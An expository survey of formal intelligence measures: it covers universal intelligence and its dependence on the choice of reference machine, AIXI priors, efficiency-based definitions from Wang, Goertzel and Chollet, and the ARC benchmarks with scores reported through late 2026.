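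They wrote that the next task was to build a practical test. They suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that takes running time into account, such as the one in the C-test. A tester could then generate environments at random, or go through them from the shortest program to the longest, resetting the agent each time so that it couldn't learn the order. They expected building the test to be a significant project in its own right.

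They also knew that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the machine.

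## Testing the formula and finding its dependence on an arbitrary choice

Within four years of the 2007 paper, researchers had built two kinds of test based on universal intelligence. For both, they had to change the formula to make it usable and decide how to generate the environments. Other researchers were studying how much the choice of reference machine affects the results. With the right machine, almost any agent can score higher than almost any other.

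### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first described the obstacles to using the formula as a test. It sums over infinitely many environments, lets the agent act forever in each, and relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. Sampling environments by weight doesn't help much, because the simplest ones keep turning up. In their rough example, about sixteen environments of 4 bits or less have about 95 percent of the weight.

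They made several changes:

- **Complexity.** An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond, over a limited number of cycles. This adapts the measure used in the C-test, and it makes very slow environments unlikely to be chosen.
- **Sensitivity.** At every point, the agent must still have at least two courses of action that lead to different rewards. An environment that always pays the same fails this condition.
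- **Balance.** Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must expect 0. A negative reward needn't be a punishment. An ape might get no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling one and two for a high one.
- **Averaging.** The score is the average reward per action, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dropped the limit on total reward. If the total can never exceed 1, the average shrinks to nothing as the cycles go on.

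Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted a single test for apes, people and fast programs that didn't require the examiner to guess in advance how clever or quick the examinee is. Their test therefore adapts to the agent, starting with the simplest environment and letting the agent act for one microsecond. Each new environment lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, and none appears twice. After each environment, the test multiplies the complexity level by 1 + R/2, where R is the agent's average reward in that environment, so a perfect result raises the level by half and the worst possible result halves it. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop at any moment and take the average over all the environments so far.

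This lowers people's scores. The first 35 environments take a total of about three seconds, so a person can do almost nothing in them and scores about 0. A test of about twenty minutes has room for only fifty environments, so 70 percent of the scores being averaged are near 0. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did want speed to matter when time is short. They also allow the examiner to start with longer times, but choosing those times again requires a guess about the examinee.

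### Twenty people against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive part, to twenty people and to Q-learning, a standard learning program from the 1980s. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Q-learning keeps a table of results, like Legg and Hutter's simple learner, but also takes into account how promising the next situation looks.

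Each exercise used three to nine colored squares. Two characters, Good and Evil, repeated a fixed sequence of moves around the squares. Good left positive rewards on the squares it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The examinee also moved between squares and had to work out which symbol was Good. The symbols had no obvious meaning, because a skull and crossbones for Evil, for example, would have given the humans an advantage. A test consisted of seven exercises with 350 moves in all and took a person a little over twenty minutes. The program took the same twenty tests as the people.

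| | Average reward | Standard deviation | Correlation of reward with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.257 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.444 |

The experimenters estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed. Both people and program did worse when the sequence was harder to compress, so the test did detect some kind of difficulty. But it didn't show a clear difference between the people and the program. Calculating back from the published significance test gives a plausible range for the people's true average, from about 0.09 below the program's to about 0.05 above it. That rules out a large human lead but doesn't prove that the two were equal.

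Insa-Cabrera and colleagues counted this against the test because they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. They relied on a ranking they already trusted, much as Binet did when he kept the tasks that separated older children from younger ones. A supporter of universal intelligence could have accepted the tie instead, since Legg and Hutter themselves had thought that some learning programs might score about as well as humans. The result is a failure only to someone who is more confident that people are smarter than Q-learning than that the definition is right, as most people probably are.

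There were also more ordinary explanations. The experimenters had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar environments and kept the best, while the people had not seen the task before. Good and Evil also did not respond to what the examinee did. The experimenters still doubted that a longer or harder test would have helped the humans, who found some of the complex patterns very difficult. They blamed the method of choosing environments, which favors very simple patterns and gives examinees no chance to build on earlier knowledge or interact with others.

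Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had anticipated part of this. They suggested deliberately putting agents into the environments, because people evolved among other people, while a randomly generated environment will almost never contain another intelligent being. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) then compared several learning programs that had to cooperate or compete with other agents.

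### Writing environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, instead attributed the tie to Good and Evil following simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They also objected that the experiment no longer drew its environments from a universal machine, so it had moved far from the formula. If they are right, the tie is evidence against that particular test more than against universal intelligence.

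Legg and Veness's own test stayed closer to the formula. They generated environments by writing programs at random. If you toss a coin for each bit until the program is complete, a particular program that is n bits long comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Short programs therefore come up more often, in the proportion the formula requires, so the tester only has to average the agent's results and doesn't have to search for the shortest program. By their count, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs. The drawback of their method is that the tester never learns how complex any environment is.

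Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, as the reference machine. A BF program can move left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number there, read, write, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They threw out programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond or that never read or never wrote anything. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed, and they ran every program both ways so that a random agent would average 0, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had recommended.

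They called the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, and used it to compare six agents:

1. Random chooses its actions at random.
2. Freq remembers the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0) is basic Q-learning.
4. Q(λ) also gives credit to the earlier steps that led up to a reward.
5. HLQ(λ) does the same, but adjusts its own learning rate.
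6. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures.

With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents scored in this order, from lowest to highest, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter runs every agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer came first because its model took a long time to learn. Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid deciding how much patience is worth. Anyone using AIQ has to decide this by choosing the length of a run, and the choice affects which agent wins.

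Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols on the tape, the size of the observations, and whether the reward or the observation came first, and the results stayed much the same. But these were all variants of one language, and they acknowledged that they had tried no other. They found some comfort in this, because it meant they hadn't gone through several machines looking for one that gave a sensible ranking. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show whether a different language would have given similar results.

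### Why the ranking can flip

People who work with Kolmogorov complexity don't usually worry much about the reference machine, because of a result called the invariance theorem. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates it with the programming languages Lisp and Python. One can write a Python interpreter in Lisp. The shortest Lisp program for any string is therefore no longer than the interpreter plus the shortest Python program. The same is true the other way round, so for any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

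|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

If the interpreter takes ten thousand bits and the string takes ten million, the choice of language changes the complexity by at most a tenth of a percent. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's usual practice of proving only theorems that hold on every universal machine.

Universal intelligence doesn't have the same protection. An environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K), so adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. Ten extra bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth of what it was. Simple environments also have most of the weight, and for them the constant can be larger than the complexity.

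In the toy case, the three environments take 3, 5 and 10 bits to describe. Suppose that on another machine they take 12, 14 and 2 bits, while the agents behave as before. None of these numbers has changed by more than 9, so the invariance theorem holds with c = 9.

| Agent | Score on the original machine | Score on the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the 10-bit environment | 0.001 | 0.25 |
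| Generalist, earning 0.6 everywhere | 0.094 | 0.15 |
| Specialist in the 3-bit environment | 0.125 | 0.0002 |

The order has reversed. The agent that can do only one thing now scores higher than the generalist, because the one environment it can handle is now the simplest in the set.

### Hibbard's machine

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proved that this can happen with the full formula too. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how to build a universal machine that favors any chosen environment. A journal version followed in 2009.

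Suppose the favorite environment is one that rewards winning at chess. On Hibbard's machine, the program "1" produces the chess environment. A program that starts with eleven zeros does whatever the rest of it would do on an ordinary machine. Any other program runs forever and produces nothing. The machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with eleven zeros added to the front. But chess now has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together weigh less than 1/2,000. An agent's universal intelligence is half its chess score plus a negligible amount. Deep Blue would rank near the top, although Legg and Hutter put it near the bottom of their ranking.

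Adding more zeros would reduce the weight of every other environment further. So if one agent does better than another in even one environment, the first agent will have a higher overall score under some choice of reference machine.

Hibbard concluded that some restriction on the machine is necessary. He first replaced the universal machine with finite state machines, which have a limited number of internal states, and set a minimum and maximum for that number. Because only finitely many machines fall within those limits, complex environments no longer have to count for less than simple ones.

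But this led back to the no-free-lunch problem. If no environment can return to an earlier state, and all machines with the same number of states have equal weight, then every agent gets the same score. For every machine that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, another is identical except that it gives 0 there. An agent can reach that state only once, so it can't distinguish the two machines before it acts there, and it behaves the same way in both up to that point. Across the whole set, every reward is therefore equally common, whatever the agent does.

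The weights therefore had to be uneven, but not so uneven that one environment determined the result. Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, again with limits on their length. Small changes in an agent's actions would then usually have small effects, as they often do in the physical world, and an agent could learn from similar cases. He thought the useful weights were those that reflected some features of our own world.

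Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agreed that his lower limit on complexity would reduce the dependence on the reference machine. But they didn't see how to choose the limit, and a test without simple environments can't distinguish between weak examinees.

### AIXI with the wrong beliefs

Hibbard's argument concerned the measure, but Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that the reference machine can also ruin Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI. The weights AIXI gives to environments come from a reference machine and work like beliefs about how likely each environment is. Most of the paper's proofs rely on the fact that AIXI's starting beliefs remain legitimate when you mix in extra weight for any computable environment, as long as every other environment keeps some weight.

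One of their machines makes AIXI indifferent to everything. Suppose that AIXI counts rewards only over a fixed number of cycles, its lifetime, and has two possible actions. On this machine, every program starts with one bit for each of those cycles. If the bit is 1, the machine switches AIXI's action for the other one. All combinations of bits are equally likely, so AIXI expects the same results from every plan, and its choice depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, since even its shortest program has more bits than AIXI's lifetime has cycles, and the construction stops working if the lifetime is longer.

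The other construction is more worrying. It works for any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. The environment behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. If AIXI starts out about 99 percent sure that it is in this environment, it expects a reward of at most about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, from doing anything else. So if it expects more than that from doing nothing, it does nothing.

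AIXI won't discover that it is wrong, either. As long as it does nothing, the hell environment and its ordinary expectations predict exactly the same observations, so no observation can change the probability it assigns to hell. It would have to try something else to find out, which it avoids because of the risk of hell.

From this they derived three results about universal intelligence.

- **AIXI can score close to the minimum.** Some agent gets the lowest possible score by seeking as little reward as it can. No computer can run that agent, but a program with a large enough table of its moves can come close. A suitable fear of hell makes AIXI follow that program. Measured on the original machine, AIXI is then almost as unintelligent as an agent can be.
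- **An unchanged AIXI can fail on another measure.** Find out what AIXI does first, and give 99 percent of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and every other action leads to full reward forever. AIXI scores at most 0.01. Any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
- **Any computable policy can score close to the maximum.** Measure the policy on a machine that sends everyone who departs from it to hell. No agent can then do much better, so doing nothing becomes very nearly the most intelligent policy. Its score may still be low in absolute terms, because the threat of hell works by lowering the best score that anyone can get.

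Leike and Hutter proved that when all computable environments are included, no agent is better than another in every environment, which would have made their order independent of the weights. If agent B does better than agent A somewhere, the two must act differently at some point. One can then build an environment that leads to that point and gives a reward of 1 forever for A's choice and 0 forever for anything else, so that A does better than B there. Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that some machine will rank A above B, even if A seems much less intelligent.

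The choice of reference machine matters less for prediction. A program that predicts a sequence sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it eventually recovers from bad starting beliefs, and changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI, by contrast, learns only about what it tries. Adding a drive to explore can fix this, and Tor Lattimore designed an agent that approaches the best possible average result on any machine. But his agent has to explore even when it predicts that an action would probably be very damaging or dangerous. His solution is also a method for building an agent, so it doesn't settle which machine to use when comparing agents.

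These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents very differently. Legg and Veness's results give some reason to hope that they wouldn't, but settling the question requires comparing more than one language.

### Looking for a natural machine

The most natural reply, and the one Legg and Hutter had in mind, is to use a simple machine. Legg and Veness chose BF for that reason, and it seems to have worked, since their ranking was sensible. But the reply doesn't settle which simple machine to use. Legg and Veness point out that a machine like Lisp makes list-based environments more common, while one like Prolog, a language built around logic, favors environments with logical rules.

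Simplicity is also hard to define without first choosing a machine to measure it on. One idea is to accept only machines that can translate to and from a standard machine with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their numbers also suggest that a limit on translation length might admit some of the machines it was meant to exclude. A machine with a 1 percent version of the hell environment needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and translating the other way also takes few bits if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing.

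Another approach is to choose a machine that resembles the real world. Legg and Veness thought this would be the best use of a complex machine, perhaps one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, though it would be much harder to develop. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a good reason to want one, which is that nobody would ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth, when Google's system can already drive. A realistic machine would give scores that matter to us, but they would only measure how well agents do in our world, and Legg and Hutter wanted a universal measure.

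In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice by averaging over all universal machines. He imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with easier translations more likely, and looked for the share of time each machine would get in the long run. Those shares would have given every machine a weight without anyone choosing it, but Müller found that no stable long-run shares exist. Averaging over a list of favorite languages would still prevent a single odd machine from deciding the ranking, but someone would have to choose which languages to include.

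Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, instead allow rewards from −1 to 1 and add the requirement that every environment be as complex as its opposite, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores rewards then scores exactly 0, because it loses in the opposite environment whatever it wins by luck in the first. An agent that seeks punishment as skillfully as another seeks reward gets the other agent's score with a minus sign.

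This gives the scores a sensible zero point. An agent that does nothing always scores 0, and so does Deep Blue if it plays to win regardless of the rewards. But the requirement can't pick out a natural machine, because Alexander and Hutter's proof shows that any universal machine can be made symmetric by adding a keyword to the start of each program that determines whether the rewards are reversed. Hibbard's chess machine would meet the requirement after this change. On that machine, a chess program that could detect whether it was supposed to win or lose would still outscore a good generalist.

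Alexander and Hutter also ask whether an agent with a very negative score should count as intelligent, a question that did not arise with the original formula. By analogy, someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the right answers. They regard the score without its minus sign as an equally valid measure. It measures how consistently an agent can push rewards to an extreme, while the signed score measures performance.

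They also suggest that dependence on the machine might be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence and each could have its own machine. Someone interested in chess could use a machine on which chess is simple. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view of its own measure, which compares how many independent outputs a system can produce with the length of its description. The score depends on the chosen domain of inputs and outputs, which the paper says is "not a defect". Choosing a machine for each kind of intelligence makes the formula more flexible, but it means giving up on a single ranking of all agents. Meumann's objection to Stern also applies again, because the formula doesn't determine which machine puts the right values on different kinds of adaptation.

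### A measure that people improved but never settled

No one has found a natural machine since. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to several agents learning together, assumes a fixed reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) rules out some candidates but doesn't identify a natural machine. If some class of machines is especially good for prediction, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights for other machines.

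Other researchers have kept the general idea but dropped the original weights. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies the energy cost of intelligence, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula but replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each weighted for difficulty. That makes the score computable, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, so even a perfect reference machine wouldn't help for its purposes. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

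Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version of the C-test uses a language model as the reference machine. He cites Legg and Hutter's formula, the AIQ test and the 2015 results. A language model is not a simple machine, but it encodes much of what people know, so it is closer to the realistic kind of machine that Legg and Veness had in mind. But its estimates of complexity may change from one model to the next.

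These researchers built on earlier work rather than just producing new definitions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted random agents to score 0, Legg and Veness achieved this with an extra bit, and Alexander and Hutter based a theorem on that technique. They offered the theorem as an answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what makes a good machine. Hutter helped develop the original formula and co-wrote both the paper that called it "entirely subjective" and the later attempt to improve it.

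Universal intelligence also lacks the kind of convergence that computability had. All universal machines can compute the same functions, but the programs they need are only roughly the same length. That difference doesn't matter for computability, but universal intelligence depends on program length, so each machine gives its own version of the measure. The proofs show that these versions can differ on which of two agents is more intelligent.

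## Definitions that count efficiency, and surveys of what experts accept

An agent's universal intelligence depends only on the rewards it earns, whichever reference machine is used. An agent that needs a power station scores the same as one that runs on a watch battery if they behave identically. A few definitions in the 2007 collection conflict with this because they mention limits on knowledge, time or computation. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as making the best use of limited resources to achieve goals. These definitions disagree with universal intelligence about whether intelligence is what a system achieves or how little it needs to achieve it, so rewording can't resolve the conflict.

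### A rat with a human mind

Legg and Hutter thought resource limits in a definition of intelligence were either "superfluous, or wrong". If every possible agent has limited resources, mentioning the limits adds nothing. If the limits aren't a basic fact about the world, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to say the resulting machines weren't intelligent. They also pointed out that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

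The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but a weaker one against counting other resources. Suppose two students solve the same unfamiliar problem, one after an hour with a page of notes and the other after a month with a tutor. Most people would call the first student more intelligent. Legg and Hutter partly allow for this, because an agent that learns quickly starts collecting rewards sooner, and they say such an agent could be called "data efficient". They leave out computational efficiency, which they consider a key goal of AI research but not part of what intelligence means.

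### Wang's condition and Goertzel's ratio

Legg and Hutter quoted four definitions that mention limited resources and suggested that the mention might be superfluous in three of them. The fourth, written by the AI researcher Pei Wang in 1995, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang means that the system has finite processing capacity, has to respond in real time, and may face tasks that nobody foresaw.

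Many programs run on finite computers without meeting Wang's condition. A program that sorts a list, for example, has a method that always works, and it takes as long as the method requires. Its designer made sure it would have enough knowledge and resources. A doctor in an emergency ward, by contrast, has to act before the test results arrive and may have to change the treatment later. Wang thinks only situations like the doctor's call for intelligence.

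The rat example doesn't affect Wang's definition, since he doesn't divide ability by resources. A rat and a human can cope equally well with insufficient resources. The argument about a new kind of computing is more of a problem for him. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, but it isn't intelligent at all by Wang's definition because it needs unlimited computation.

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, did propose a ratio. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) contains two measures based on Legg and Hutter's. Both let the person doing the measuring choose weights for environments and goals, so that they can reflect the world in which the agent has to live. The first, "pragmatic general intelligence", adds up the agent's weighted success. The second, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also divides by the computation used.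 Leaving out the probabilities of using different amounts of computation, it is

the sum of (weight of environment × weight of goal × expected success / computation used).

Legg and Hutter had described something similar as the efficiency of intelligence. With Goertzel's two measures, people can report ability and efficiency separately, without deciding which one to call intelligence.

However, dividing by computation can rank a system that does very little above a capable one. A program that succeeds 10 percent of the time with one unit of computation scores 0.1, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time with a hundred units scores 0.009. Goertzel's second measure would also put the rat above the human if the rat's smaller brain used less computation.

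### Chollet's formula

François Chollet wanted to count information instead of computation. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and what it experienced. His reason is that developers can buy skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone shows little about how the system will cope with something new. In simplified notation, his formula is

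intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of (generalization difficulty / (priors + experience))].

The average covers a *scope*, the set of tasks the measurer cares about, each with a value. Chollet thinks a measure without a chosen scope makes no sense. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, but no human body can function on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when experimenters asked for the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and wants to measure machines on tasks that matter to humans.

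The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

*Priors* are the share of that program that the system already has before training. If the program is 1,000 bits long and the system's initial state leaves 900 of them to fill in, its priors are 0.1.

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, also measured as a share of the 1,000 bits. Irrelevant data doesn't count, and neither does practice after the system has learned everything it needs. But if a slow learner misses something the first time and has to receive it again, the repetition counts, so its experience can add up to much more than 1.

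*Generalization difficulty* measures how much the training leaves out. It is the share of the 1,000 bits that someone would still be missing if they had the system's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly during training. (Chollet's formula gives this share, though his wording at one point suggests the share that the program and initial state explain.) If the program also works on the test, the difficulty is zero.

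This conflicts with the usual preference for simple explanations. In Chollet's example, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it gets a third point wrong, because −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that stores every point and copies the nearest one gets it right. If the third point had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong, so the example shows only that the simplest rule can fail.

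Chollet's formula also needs a reference machine, but it uses program lengths in ratios, while Legg and Hutter's uses them as exponents. The choice of machine therefore barely changes the share of a long solution that a system knew in advance. The measure of experience is more sensitive to that choice, because it adds up many small differences and the choice can affect each one.

### The veteran and the fast learner

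Suppose two systems learn a new card game. One trains for a very long time and eventually wins 95 percent of its games. The other learns quickly but never wins more than 80 percent. Chollet recommends comparing systems at a skill level both can reach, so the table uses 80 percent. The table also assumes that the game has a value of 1 and that training always succeeds.

| | Veteran | Fast learner |
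|---|---|---|
| Final share of games won | 95% | 80% |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience needed to reach 80% | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chollet's score at 80% | 0.8 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.40 |

The veteran wins more games, but the fast learner scores eight times as high on efficiency. A third system with a perfect strategy built in would win more games than either, but it would score zero on efficiency because its generalization difficulty would be zero.

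Fixing the level of skill avoids the main problem with Goertzel's ratio, because a system that is cheap but hopeless never reaches the threshold.

Chollet's main formula, like Legg and Hutter's, ignores computation, energy and brain size, so a rat that learned exactly as a human does would get the same score as the human. Chollet lists these factors as things others could add. Both formulas also reward learning quickly from data. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalize an agent for years of training or built-in knowledge it had before the test, but Chollet's does.

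The veteran is the better choice for playing this card game, but the fast learner's score is more useful for guessing how it would do at the next one, provided the next one is within the same scope. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a sensible middle position. Its main speaker likes Chollet's definition and accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

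### ARC, a test of efficiency that scored achievement

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, so he published a test alongside it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It had 1,000 puzzles, most made by hand. A typical puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The person or program taking the test has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that Chollet believed to be innate in humans, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Three people with high IQs solved every puzzle between them.

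ARC gave every test-taker the same few examples for each puzzle, which limited experience within the puzzle, but the score was just the share of puzzles solved. ARC therefore measured achievement, under conditions meant to make achievement depend on efficient learning. It didn't measure how much a system had learned before the test. Chollet had written that such a test shouldn't be used for machines with more extensive priors than humans have. That may rule out language models, which train on an enormous amount of human writing, depending on how much of their knowledge helps with colored grids.

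In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7 percent of one set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. Someone who cares about achievement would report the higher score, while someone who cares about efficiency would weigh the extra 12 points against the added computation.

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. The definition stayed the same, since the new puzzles still used static grids. But the foundation also compares scores with costs. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Cost depends largely on computation, which Chollet's 2019 formula leaves out, so the leaderboard is closer to Goertzel in this respect.

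Costs vary far more than scores do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without neural networks that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. The leaderboard lists the budget for competition entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. If the score were accuracy divided by cost, Case and Danger's program would score more than a thousand times higher than a perfect entry that spent the whole budget. Case and Danger make the much more reasonable claim that their program demonstrates that symbolic reasoning can help.

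The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24.03 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25 percent, and that three other teams passed 85 percent.

Some researchers still use the first ARC puzzles, for reasons close to Chollet's original ones. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. He considers the first ARC unsolved as a test of learning from little data, excluding language models and systems that use large amounts of artificial training data or built-in human knowledge. This kind of experiment controls for priors much better than testing a language model does, though a score of 44 percent would be unimpressive on most leaderboards.

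### Counting moves instead of answers

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a better ARC would be interactive and would score how much feedback a system needed before it could reliably give the right answer. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes close to this. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. It measures "action efficiency", the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system gets 100 percent if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as a human baseline set by first-time players.

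This redesign refined the measurement by making the score depend directly on how much experience a system needs in the game, which was one of the terms in the 2019 formula. The paper acknowledges that data, time, computation and risk are different resources, and calls it an "opinionated decision" to represent them all by moves. Counting moves makes humans and machines easy to compare, but a system can compute for hours between moves without losing points, and its earlier training still doesn't count against it.

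At launch, the best score among leading models was 0.51 percent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that much of the difficulty came from the harness, the software connecting the model to the game. The same model scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened, and plan with it. Their system reached about 99 percent on the public games, although it replayed games with low scores using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

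The table shows later scores with two kinds of harness. The standard harness preserves only the notes a model saves between moves. A provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
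| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which lists costs of about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. The December figures come from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same setup. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people also keep their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter, models now learn these games in about as few moves as people do, or fewer. Anyone who defines intelligence by this kind of efficiency should count that as a major result. Someone who counts money or training data could still say that people are more efficient.

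Using fewer moves doesn't always cost more money. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and cost about $48,000. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7 percent and cost $26,000, because it made fewer moves, which saved more than the extra reasoning cost.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that definitions based on performance and on skill acquisition measure different quantities and so give different verdicts on the same systems. It uses the 24 percent score from 2025 as an example. The scores of late 2026 make the verdicts more similar, because the best systems now do well on both kinds of test. But the definitions are still as different as they were, and would still rank the veteran and the fast learner in opposite orders.

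ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will require creating new ideas as well as applying known ones. That would do more than refine the measurement, because Chollet's formula doesn't include invention. Under the formula, a system scores well by acquiring skills with little information, whether or not its solutions are original.

### What researchers say they accept

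Chollet wrote that he didn't expect his definition to achieve broad consensus. Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis tried to find out whether any definition had. In *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they described a survey in which researchers and other professionals rated how much they agreed with each of a list of published definitions. The survey eventually had 567 respondents. Among the definitions of machine intelligence, Wang's received the most agreement.

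This was a notable success for a definition that Legg and Hutter had seemed to consider wrong, but it doesn't show that most respondents wanted resource limits in the definition. The survey's version of Wang's definition also mentions adapting to the environment, handling unexpected tasks and learning from experience. Adaptation and learning have been popular since the 1921 symposium, and respondents could have agreed with the definition mainly because of those parts.

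Rating definitions one at a time also hides conflicts. A respondent can agree with both Wang's definition and one based purely on achieving goals, without noticing that AIXI is intelligent under one but not the other. Asking people to rank a few difficult cases, such as AIXI, the rat and the veteran, would have tested their agreement better. Monett and Lewis didn't claim to have found a consensus, and in 2019 they published *Cognitive Biases Undermine Consensus on Definitions of Intelligence and Limit Understanding* with a colleague, Hoge.

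### The 2020 exchange

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang judged definitions by Carnap's four standards and argued that his own did best. Chen took the standards from Wang and used them to reach a different definition. The standards are useful for making people explain their choices, but evidently people can apply the same standards and still choose different definitions.

In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a special issue of commentaries on Wang's article, with a reply by Wang. Legg and Chollet contributed, so supporters of all three approaches took part. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, preferred John McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which doesn't require a system to work with insufficient resources. Peter Stone wanted a broader definition of AI. The roboticist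 Alan Winfield argued that intelligence isn't one thing.

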